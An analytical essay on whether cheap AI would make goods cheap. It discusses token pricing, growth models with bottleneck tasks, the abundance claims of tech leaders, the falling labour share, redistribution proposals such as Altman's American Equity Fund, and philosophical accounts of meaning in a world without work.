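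These indexes measure what the average token costs, whatever its quality. They fell partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices and partly because businesses moved to cheaper models. Agents also lower the average, because they reread the same material many times and providers charge much less for text they have already stored. The leading models' share of the tokens in Ramp's data fell from 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent in September. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* had already concluded that Anthropic's Fable 5, at roughly $10 per million tokens, cost more than most businesses would pay for extra performance.

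Token use kept growing quickly, but Ramp found that business spending on tokens was flat in both August and September. Its economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that this was the first time use had risen without spending rising too. Flat spending at falling prices implies a price elasticity of demand of about one. If the price falls by a fifth, for instance, use must rise by a quarter to keep spending level.

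This is a rough estimate, and the true response to price may well be weaker. More firms were adopting AI during those months and the models were improving, so use would have grown somewhat even at constant prices. The heaviest users also seem less responsive than the average. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that the top 1 per cent of spenders, who provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August. But the response could be stronger over a longer period, because businesses need time to find uses for something that has just become cheap, and two months is short compared with the decades of steam engine use that Jevons described.

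The price of renting chips is a better guide to whether total computing demand is growing, and it rose in 2026 while token prices fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips concludes that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. That may be true, but the two price trends alone don't establish it, because tokens can become cheaper to produce even as chips become more expensive to rent. For example, if a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 4 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 50 cents in rent. If the rent rises to $3 but better software lets the chip produce 10 million tokens an hour, the cost falls to 30 cents.

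Rising rents suggest that demand for computing is growing faster than the supply of chips, which is consistent with a Jevons paradox. In June Altman said that demand for AI showed "the infrastructure challenge ahead of us", and Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) noted that a shortage of computing can stop AI companies from serving all their customers. But the companies also use these chips for their own training and research, so the rents don't show how much of the demand comes from customers taking advantage of cheaper tokens.

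## Would cheap intelligence make everything else cheap?

Few households spend much on AI, so a fall in its price saves them little directly. The larger promise is that cheap AI will bring down the price of food, housing and medicine. The argument is that AI makes thinking cheap, that robots run by AI will do the same for physical work, and that prices should then fall towards zero because thinking and physical work make up most of the cost of things.

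The premise about labour is stronger than it looks, because the price of materials also includes labour. Timber makes up part of the cost of a chair, but much of the price of timber is the pay of the people who felled, sawed and delivered it. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that around two thirds of GDP goes to labour. The other third goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies, and free labour would not by itself make land free.

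### What the advocates promise

Altman stated the argument most plainly in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $300,000 house would cost less than $10,000 after ten years. In his example, robots use solar power to build a house on land the buyer already owns, from natural resources mined and refined on site. The house costs little more than the rent of the robots, which is low because other robots made them. The example works partly because the buyer has already paid for the land and the raw materials in it.

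Other advocates promise less, or base their case on something other than labour. In their 2012 book *Abundance*, Peter Diamandis, who founded the X Prize contests, and the journalist Steven Kotler promised "a life of possibility" rather than luxury. They argued that technology often makes scarce things plentiful. Aluminium ore is common, but the metal was expensive until chemists learned in the 1880s to extract it with electricity. AI was one of several technologies they expected to make water, food and schooling plentiful too.

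The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), arguing that if both intelligence and energy become too cheap to meter, all physical goods will end up as cheap as pencils. His list of "patron saints" includes two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The movement's founders want civilisation to capture more energy and produce more intelligence, and they don't particularly mind whether that intelligence is human. They see cheap goods mostly as a side effect, and their goal could be met without lowering anyone's rent.

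Hassabis expects "radical abundance" to come through science. He wants AI to solve "root node" problems, whose solutions make many others possible. Cheap fusion power, for example, would make it cheap to take the salt out of seawater, which would relieve water shortages. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had already used "Radical Abundance" as the title of a 2013 book, but his version did not depend on AGI. He expected abundance to come from molecular machinery that would assemble products with atomic precision out of common materials.

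Musk's promise of abundance relies on robots. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, he called superintelligence combined with humanoid robots the only path to a good future that he could foresee, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). A month earlier he had said that superintelligence could make a castle as a "side project", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* (2026). Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) states that "Growth is infinite" on the grounds that better technology can remedy resource shortages, though it also calls time "our most limited resource".

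Musk's estimates are more restrained than his slogans. In an October 2026 podcast, which Huxiu translated, he said that models working only with text could raise world output by just 20 to 30 per cent, and that robots would add much more. According to IT之家's *马斯克描绘AI时代的“童话”* (2026), he expects a humanoid robot to be five times as productive as a person, so 20 to 30 million of them could match the output of everyone now working in the United States. At five to one, 30 million robots would do the work of 150 million people, close to the number of Americans with jobs.

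### The part of the bill that stays

Suppose that a share s of a household's spending falls in price by a factor k, and that other prices stay the same. The household's old basket of goods then costs

(1 − s) + s/k

of what it did before. If 60 per cent of the basket becomes a hundred times cheaper, the result is 0.4 + 0.006, or 0.406. A thousandfold fall would give 0.4006, and no fall can take the figure below 0.4. The household could buy at most two and a half times its old basket, which would be a large gain but nowhere near the end of scarcity. Utility executives made the same point in the 1950s, when they explained why free nuclear fuel would not mean free electricity.

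A household could do better than this by buying more of what has become cheap, or worse if the remaining prices rise. The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why they might, using the performing arts as his main example. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's time. Suppose a factory worker and a barber each earn $20 an hour. The worker makes ten lamps an hour and the barber gives two haircuts, so the labour in a lamp costs $2 and the labour in a haircut costs $10. If the factory's productivity and pay both double, a lamp still costs $2 in labour. But the barber can now earn $40 an hour at the factory, so the labour cost of a haircut has to rise to $20 to keep barbers from leaving. A haircut that cost as much as five lamps now costs as much as ten. Baumol's cost disease is this rise in the relative cost of work whose productivity grows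 slowly while productivity elsewhere grows fast.

Baumol stressed that a society with cost disease can still afford its haircuts, since it has become richer. The disease depends on workers being able to leave for better-paid jobs. If robots took the factory jobs but could not cut hair, former factory workers might compete to be barbers, which would push down barbers' pay and make haircuts cheap.

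### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti use a similar idea to estimate what AI could do for a whole economy. In their model, production consists of many tasks, all of them essential, so the scarcest task limits total output. They call such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who drew on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger after a rubber seal, the O-ring, failed. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by

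(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another.

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so with σ at one half, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output would rise by just under a fifth. This is close to Musk's figure for text models, so Musk and the economists disagree less about office work than about how soon robots could do everything else.

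The estimate of a fifth is sensitive to its assumptions, however. With σ at one half the gain would be 50 per cent, and at three quarters output would more than triple. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the office workers AI replaces contribute nothing afterwards. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and be as productive there, the gain in the same model would be about 78 per cent. The estimate of a fifth therefore seems to fit the first few years best, before people have changed jobs.

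Computing is the best historical evidence for weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. American economic growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through both electrification and the internet.

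Long-run growth depends on whether there are essential tasks that machines can never do. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where machines never take over the last 5 per cent of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity at the other 95 per cent would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which the model sets at half a per cent a year. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes.

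These two futures look the same for a long time. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 in either case. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can become infinite in the model because it includes no land or other fixed resource. The model's historical figures are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industry had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

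Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that AGI can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and output then grows in step with computing. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because it isn't important enough to justify the computing (Fortune, 2026). Even in this world, computing is scarce and every use of it has a cost.

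Some writers think the economists are too cautious about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones allows. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50 per cent if automation becomes nearly complete. Part of its case against lasting bottlenecks is that rules holding AI back would have to survive for decades while everybody could see how much money they were costing. That is a fair point about rules, but it doesn't apply to tasks that machines cannot do.

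### What thinking cannot speed up

Amodei has given the most careful account of these limits by the head of an AI company. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he treats intelligence as one input among several and asks how much more of it would raise output. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and a drug trial that must follow patients for five years can't finish sooner. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, must wait for a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, regulations and habits slow people down, and the laws of physics can't be changed.

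His forecast shows how strong he thinks these limits are. He imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than most Nobel prize winners, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed, and expects them to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. Progress would be about ten times faster, even though scientific labour would have increased by far more than that. He thinks AI would gradually get around some of the limits, for instance by designing better experiments, but would never remove all of them.

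Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI will not create more land. If robots cut the cost of building a house to nothing, a buyer would still have to pay for the plot. They might pay more for it than before, because rival buyers would also have saved on construction and could bid higher.

The economist Fred Hirsch extended this argument in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He distinguished material goods, which an economy can keep producing, from positional goods, such as the concert tickets in Banks's Culture. A quiet suburb stops being quiet when everyone moves there, and a degree helps less in getting a job when every applicant has one. "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," he wrote. Growth makes this competition worse, because people who have satisfied their material wants spend more of their income on position.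 In the basket formula, the share s that can become cheap shrinks as people grow richer.

### Robots that build robots

The advocates' best reply is that more labour could relieve most of today's bottlenecks. Altman suggests that people might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, after which the robots could dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres. A factory that makes a million robots a year would need 30 years to make Musk's 30 million, whereas a million robots that could double their number every year would pass that total in five years.

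This loop has not started. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk expects a useful robot to be made at scale around the end of 2027, and that Tesla's line in Fremont could eventually make up to a million a year. Tesla has no revenue from the robots yet. Musk said scaling up production is far harder than designing the robot, since almost every part is new. He also said existing suppliers cannot provide enough chips, so Tesla plans its own chip plant, with volume production in late 2028.

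Until robots can run the whole supply chain, its slowest part limits how fast production can grow. The Information reports that buyers wait three to four years for a new gas turbine and that the price of copper rose 45 per cent in a year. Altman discussed energy as the binding constraint on making chips in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). These limits are probably temporary if robots become able to mine copper and build turbines, since that would ease both shortages.

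Energy would become a harder limit later. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would exceed that in about 35 years. An economy can grow faster than its energy use, but probably not by enough to sustain 30 per cent growth for long on one planet. Musk's answer is to expand into space. Rogers (2026) reports in *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference* that he wants to put data centres in orbit, partly because "the pitchfork level" for those on the ground is "pretty high".

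Robots could remove most limits that come from a shortage of workers or equipment. But people would still compete for rank and location. Plentiful sunlight in orbit, for example, doesn't help somebody who wants a flat near their parents. Experiments on living things would also still take time, and building would still need permission.

### Scarcity by rule

In another book called *Abundance*, published in 2025, Klein and Thompson argue that the United States has chosen many of its shortages by making permission to build hard to get. Zoning rules stop developers from building homes where people want to live, and environmental reviews and lawsuits delay railways and power lines that a government has already approved. In 2008, for example, California's voters approved a high-speed railway that was supposed to link Los Angeles and San Francisco by 2020, but it missed that date. Klein and Thompson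 are liberals who want government to be able to build quickly.

In their argument, AI is part of the abundance but not its cause. The book opens with a scene from 2050 in which AI has shortened the working week. The two programmes also depend on each other, because data centres need power lines and permits, and cheaper house designs are of little use where nobody is allowed to build the houses. AI could help developers write permit applications faster, but their opponents could also use it to speed up their objections.

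Andreessen makes a similar diagnosis from the right. Fortune (2023) quotes his complaint that innovation is "virtually forbidden" in education, health care and housing, where prices have soared while televisions and software have become cheaper. He predicted a world in which a wall-sized television costs $100 and a college degree costs $1 million. Baumol's cost disease explains much of this pattern without any ban, because teaching and nursing take far more human time than making a television. The economists Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok concluded in 2019 that it accounts for most of the rise in education and health care prices. Housing fits Andreessen's explanation better, since zoning directly limits how many homes a piece of land can hold.

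### Prices so far

So far, building AI has made several things more expensive. AP's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (2026) put investment in data centres at more than $700 billion for the year, and reported that this spending had raised the prices of memory chips, processors and electricity. Economists expected it to keep pushing up inflation until at least the end of 2026, though by less than in the spike of 2021 to 2023. Thompson also argued in October 2026 that the build-out was raising costs.

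The evidence on electricity is more mixed. A large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid, or raise them by forcing a utility to build new capacity. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*, reports that data centres had been lowering costs but that the scale of new construction threatens to reverse this. John Q (2026) argues in *AI Electricity use* that current AI use needs little power, but that the growth needed to justify AI companies' valuations is "staggering".

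Higher prices during a construction boom are only weak evidence against the long-run promise, because the spending comes before the output. Productivity will be a better test, since goods cannot become much cheaper to make unless each hour of work produces more of them. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses has grown by an average of about 2.1 per cent a year since the late 1940s. At that rate it doubles in about 33 years, whereas Altman imagined in his essay that prices would halve every two years.

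## Who would own the abundance, and what people would do with it

Cheap goods still have a price, and most people pay for what they buy out of their wages. Suppose a bakery takes in $1 million a year, spends $600,000 of it on bakers, and then replaces them with machines that cost $100,000 a year. The bakers lose their wages whether the savings go to customers or to the owner. Competition could halve the price of bread if rival bakeries do the same, but an owner with no serious rivals can keep the extra $500,000.

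A household can therefore become poorer while goods become cheaper. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of the basket becomes a hundred times cheaper, a household that has lost 90 per cent of its income could afford a quarter of its old basket. A household whose income comes from shares and hasn't changed could afford nearly two and a half baskets.

Displaced workers may not find new jobs, as the usual reply says they will and as they have after every earlier wave of machines, because AGI could do the new jobs too. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, the share of output that goes to workers approaches zero in the long run, though their pay need not fall.

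### The labour share

Workers' share of American income is already declining. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, an International Business Times article of December 2026. The share is on course to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. The figure is lower than the two thirds that Jones and Tonetti use, mainly because it excludes self-employed people's earnings from pay and counts the wear on buildings and machines as part of total income.

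The fall in workers' share of national income is weak evidence about AI. The share was around 58 per cent in 1970, so most of the fall happened before chatbots were widely used. Pay can also rise while the share falls. If national income rises from $100 to $110 and pay rises from $50 to $54.60, workers are 9 per cent better off, but their share drops to 49.6 per cent. The data-centre boom may also lower the share even if AI replaces no workers, because chips wear out quickly and the income that covers their replacement counts as capital income. A better test would be whether the share falls fastest in the industries that use AI most.

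The investors and executives who promise abundance mostly expect labour's share of income to keep falling. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early OpenAI investor, told Fortune (2026) that AI would shift income dramatically from labour towards capital.

### Frase's four futures

In *Four Futures*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, the American writer Peter Frase (2011) assumed that machines could do all the necessary work. He then asked whether a society that owned such machines would have plentiful energy and materials, and whether its people would share them as equals.

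| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

Frase's communism is roughly the world of *Star Trek*. Under his socialism nobody has to work, but resources are limited, so everyone receives an equal allowance of energy and materials and may trade it. In exterminism the rich live in guarded enclaves and no longer need the poor, which puts the lives of the poor in danger.

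Rentism is the most relevant to AI. Frase imagines that everyone has access to a *Star Trek* replicator, but only under licence. The licence forbids using one replicator to make another, and each object costs a fee, so Captain Picard has to pay the owner of the Earl Grey tea pattern every time he wants a cup. The tea costs almost nothing to make, and its price comes entirely from a law against copying, which the state has to enforce.

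Rentism's practical weakness is that customers need money for the fees, but the owners need hardly any employees. Frase thinks some people would still design new things, advertise them, sue over them or guard them, but machines could take over much of that work too. The owners as a group would gain from a tax that returned money to their customers, but each would prefer the others to pay it.

*Four futures* (Frase, 2016) expanded the essay into a book, and a New Statesman review picked out rentism as the future closest to the present. AI fits the description only in part. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, but it costs a good deal to run, and competition from open-weight models limits what sellers can charge for the model alone. I expect the rents to go increasingly to people who own chips, power stations and land, which nobody can copy. Commonweal complained that Frase neglects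 positional goods, such as the best places to live in a city, which would give owners something to charge for even in his communist future.

### Shares, computing power and high incomes

Some of the people who promise abundance have proposed ways to spread it. "Moore's Law for Everything" (Altman, 2021) is still the most detailed plan. It warned that "if public policy doesn't adapt accordingly, most people will end up worse off", and proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would give the fund 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive an equal payment in cash and shares.

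Altman put American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years but lose 15 per cent of their value because of the tax. The annual revenue would then be

0.025 × 0.85 × ($100 trillion + $60 trillion) = $3.4 trillion

which comes to $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Altman rounds this to about $13,500.

This is a radical plan for a company head to propose. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax, the original owners' stake would shrink by about a fifth in ten years and by half in 27. But the payment would not replace wages. American employees receive about $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits, more than four times what the fund would distribute. Altman answers that $13,500 would buy far more once AI had made goods cheap, so his plan depends on prices falling as forecast.

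Altman has since shifted from proposing that people receive shares towards proposing that they receive computing power. In May 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everybody a slice of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, to use, resell or donate to cancer research. "You own like part of the productivity," he said, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. TechSpot doubted that many people would welcome this in place of a monthly payment. The next year he suggested a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth and conceded that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025).

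A slice of computing is an odd thing to live on because its resale value depends on computing staying scarce. The closer intelligence comes to being too cheap to meter, the less each unit will fetch. Larger slices could make up for that, but people would bear the risk of a falling price, unlike with cash. If OpenAI sells intelligence on a meter, as Altman expects, the slice would resemble prepaid credit with an electricity company.

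In April 2026 Altman said he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. According to the newsletter writer Weeks, he now wants "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) the same month. Its proposals include taxes on automated labour and a national wealth fund that AI companies would help to seed, according to The Next Web (2026). The paper also warns, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that the gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI". Politicians have begun to make similar offers. Fortune reported in June that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pay Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. That payment is far less than Altman had projected for his fund.

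Musk makes a larger promise with less explanation. In a run of posts in spring 2026, he proposed a "Universal HIGH INCOME" that would use the productivity gains from AI to give everyone a high standard of living. Productivity gains reach people as higher pay, lower prices or larger profits. If they mostly become profit, somebody has to tax the profit or own the shares to fund the income. Weeks objects that redistribution requires public legislation and progressive taxation, and that without them people would depend on the goodwill of companies.

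### Who could make the owners pay

Any such law would have to pass despite the objections of some very rich people, at a time when workers had less bargaining power. Frase quotes the union song "Solidarity Forever", in which not a single wheel can turn without the workers' brain and muscle. Strikes work because employers need that labor. If robots can do the work instead, employers lose little when workers walk out.

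The journalist Garrison Lovely makes this argument about AI in the book *Obsolete*. According to Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely describes AGI as a machine that produces labour itself, and so frees capital from its need for human workers, one of its last constraints. Cassidy's *New Yorker* essay *The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance* (January 2026) draws on Marx and Keynes as well as Musk and Amodei to examine what AI could do to workers and to inequality.

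A good reply is that people who do no work can still vote. Retired people cannot strike, yet they receive some of the largest government payments in rich countries, and politicians are afraid to cut them. But pensioners have advantages that a jobless majority might lack. They paid into the system for decades, and their working children would have to support them if the state did not.

Abundance would also make it cheap to be generous. If AI multiplied output by ten, a 5 per cent tax would raise half of what the economy produces today. Frase doubts that cost is the real obstacle to sharing. He observes that hedge fund managers who already have more than they could ever spend keep seeking more, because money also gives them status and power over other people. An owner who wants servants has a reason to keep others poor even when it would cost almost nothing to make them comfortable.

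Alaska has shared wealth in this way on a small scale, paying every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The payment is very popular, but the governor still cut it by about half, to $1,022, in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed. A dividend can evidently last for decades in an ordinary democracy, but its size remains a political decision every year.

I think the critics are right that if workers' leverage is going to shrink, such a law should pass before it does. Altman's 2021 plan would start small and reach the full 2.5 per cent only after the economy had grown by half, and he wanted a constitutional amendment to stop voters from raising the rate too far. Both features were meant to make the plan acceptable and protect growth, but they would also delay the largest payments until the public might be least able to insist on them.

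### An end to work

Some enthusiasts look forward to losing their jobs to AI. On r/singularity, a Reddit forum with millions of members, people commonly hope for a basic income, an end to compulsory work, and "full-dive" virtual reality, simulated worlds that feel completely real. The forum also has many doubters, who ask why the owners of AI would support people they no longer need. Some of the more hopeful posters prefer r/accelerate, a smaller forum that bans people who want AI slowed down.

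A trial that Altman helped to fund gives a little evidence about what people do with free money. It paid 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that people with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less and spent most of that time on leisure. They knew the payments would end, and few people could live on $1,000 a month, so the trial can't show what a permanent and comfortable income would do. Keynes expected such an income to be hard on people, and two later writers have tried to work out what would make that life worth having.

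### Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, better known for warning that AI could kill everyone, wrote Fun Theory in 2008 and 2009, a series of posts about what a good future would be like to live in. He summarised them in *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) as advice for people who write about utopias.

Yudkowsky thinks most utopias sound dull because their writers describe the moment people hear the good news. Never having to work again sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but the test is how life feels on an ordinary day two months later. Writers also fill their utopias with things people are supposed to enjoy, such as singing hymns for eternity.

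He wants to remove drudgery to make room for better challenges, since making a video game easier doesn't always improve it. He thinks life also needs novelty, and people who learn faster run out of it sooner, so their minds should grow at a pace that opens up new things to understand. He also thinks people should shape their own lives, by their own strength or with tools they understand, so he prefers a world with fixed rules for everyone to one where a benevolent machine arranges each person's life. He thinks the Culture gets this wrong because its Minds overshadow the human characters.

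Some of the laws conflict with the hopes on r/singularity. Yudkowsky lists a completely realistic virtual world among the temptations that people might have to resist every day, and says that playing one great game after another doesn't make a life story. A commenter on the post objected that virtual experiences need not be disconnected, since players can learn from them, talk about them, and compete or cooperate in them. That seems right to me, and it suggests that the problem is episodes without consequences, which can happen outside a simulation too.

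Yudkowsky's least obvious law is that an extra option can harm even people who refuse it. He argues that an easy way round a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who never takes it. A climber may enjoy the summit less if there is a lift beside the path. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine that can do everything would change human activities just by being available.

### Deep Utopia

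In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and that people use it well. The result is a "solved world", where no practical purpose requires human effort and technology can reshape human nature. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that earlier utopias were "shallow" by comparison because their inhabitants still had sickness and scarcity and merely managed them better.

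Bostrom separates two ways people could become unnecessary. Shallow redundancy means there are no jobs for them. He considers this fairly manageable, because a society could teach people to live well at leisure, as some aristocrats, children and retired people have done. Deep redundancy means that leisure activities lose their practical purpose too. Somebody without a job might run to stay healthy or study a language, but in a solved world a drug or tiny machines would keep them just as fit, and they could have the language installed.

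He thinks a good deal would survive even this. People could still feel pleasure and have experiences filled with beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake. They could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They could also have purposes that come from other people and from traditions. For example, if a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, a machine can't write it for you.

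An invented goal can hold people's attention for a lifetime, as golf does. How strongly people care about something is evidently a poor guide to how much is at stake. Kirkus Reviews highlights Bostrom's remark that more people cheer a goal in football than the eradication of a disease.

### Raising a child

Raising a child is a harder test than golf because it has real consequences for someone else, the child. A hypothetical machine might comfort a baby at three in the morning without losing patience, detect an infection a day before a parent would, and teach reading in half the time.

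Parenthood without the machine is nearly ideal by the standards of Fun Theory, because it is difficult, full of surprises, and has consequences for decades. Once the machine is in the house, a parent who insists on teaching the child to read has chosen the slower way. A chess player who refuses a computer's help risks only their own game, but a parent who refuses it for the sense of achievement puts the child at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky would keep superior minds out of human pursuits, which in this case might mean leaving an infection unnoticed for an extra day.

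Bostrom's list is more convincing, though not all of it. A parent who raised a child unaided just to have a purpose would be treating the child as a means to that end. But a parent can enjoy reading a bedtime story for its own sake, and a child may want this particular person at the school play, a wish that a machine can't meet by being a better spectator. If children do better when their parents are closely involved, good care by a machine would often mean leaving the work to the parents.

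So parents would probably lose the parts of the work that depend on skill and keep the parts that depend on who they are. It is uncertain whether that would feel like enough. Some evidence suggests that parents don't hand over child care just because they can afford to. Jonathan Guryan, Erik Hurst and Melissa Kearney found in 2008 that American mothers with a college degree spent about four and a half hours a week more on child care than mothers who had not gone beyond high school, even though they also did more paid work. Some of them were no doubt trying to get their children into good colleges, a motive that a solved world might remove.

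A less comfortable answer is that technology in the solved world could change the child to prefer the machine, or the parent not to mind. If human nature is malleable, as Bostrom assumes, almost any problem of meaning can be solved this way, and it is hard to say what would count as a good solution.

Chace, a writer on AI, rejects the premise. Every problem people have solved so far has revealed several new ones, and he expects that to continue, so he prefers the writer Kevin Kelly's "protopia", a world that is very good and gets slightly better each day. His forecast may well be right, but it doesn't quite answer Bostrom, because machines could also be better than people at solving the new problems. I think Bostrom's book passes too quickly over shallow redundancy, the version that people alive today are more likely to face. Unlike aristocrats at leisure, many people who lose their jobs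 also lose money and social standing.

### Busier than ever

Altman expects people to stay busy rather than gain leisure or become redundant. In Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), a July episode of the podcast Relentless, he said that technology had long promised people more leisure and, as quoted by ¡Hola! (2026), "it has gone in that direction". But the four-hour working week had never arrived for society at large, and he didn't expect AI to change that. He said people always want more because "it's like a relative game" in which they care how they are doing compared with others. He also thinks people have a real desire to create and to feel useful, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026). He concluded that after superintelligence everyone would be much busier than they had expected, and would complain about it but "secretly" be happy.

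Working hours since Keynes give Altman some support. TechSpot objected that he seemed to have satisfying careers in mind, and that people in monotonous jobs would gladly work less for the same pay. It cited a study of companies that tried a four-day week without cutting pay, in which workers' stress fell by around 35 per cent and revenue rose by 8 per cent. Companies that volunteer for such trials are probably unusual, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are secretly happier when busy. Tangermann (2026), reporting on the interview for Futurism, added that AI was already making many employees work harder. OpenAI itself had proposed trials of a 32-hour week in a policy paper published three months before the interview.

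Altman's two motives also lead to different futures. If people mainly want to do better than others, they can stay busy forever, but half of them will always be below the median, even if everyone gets richer. If they mainly want to be useful, staying busy will satisfy them only while somebody needs what they do.
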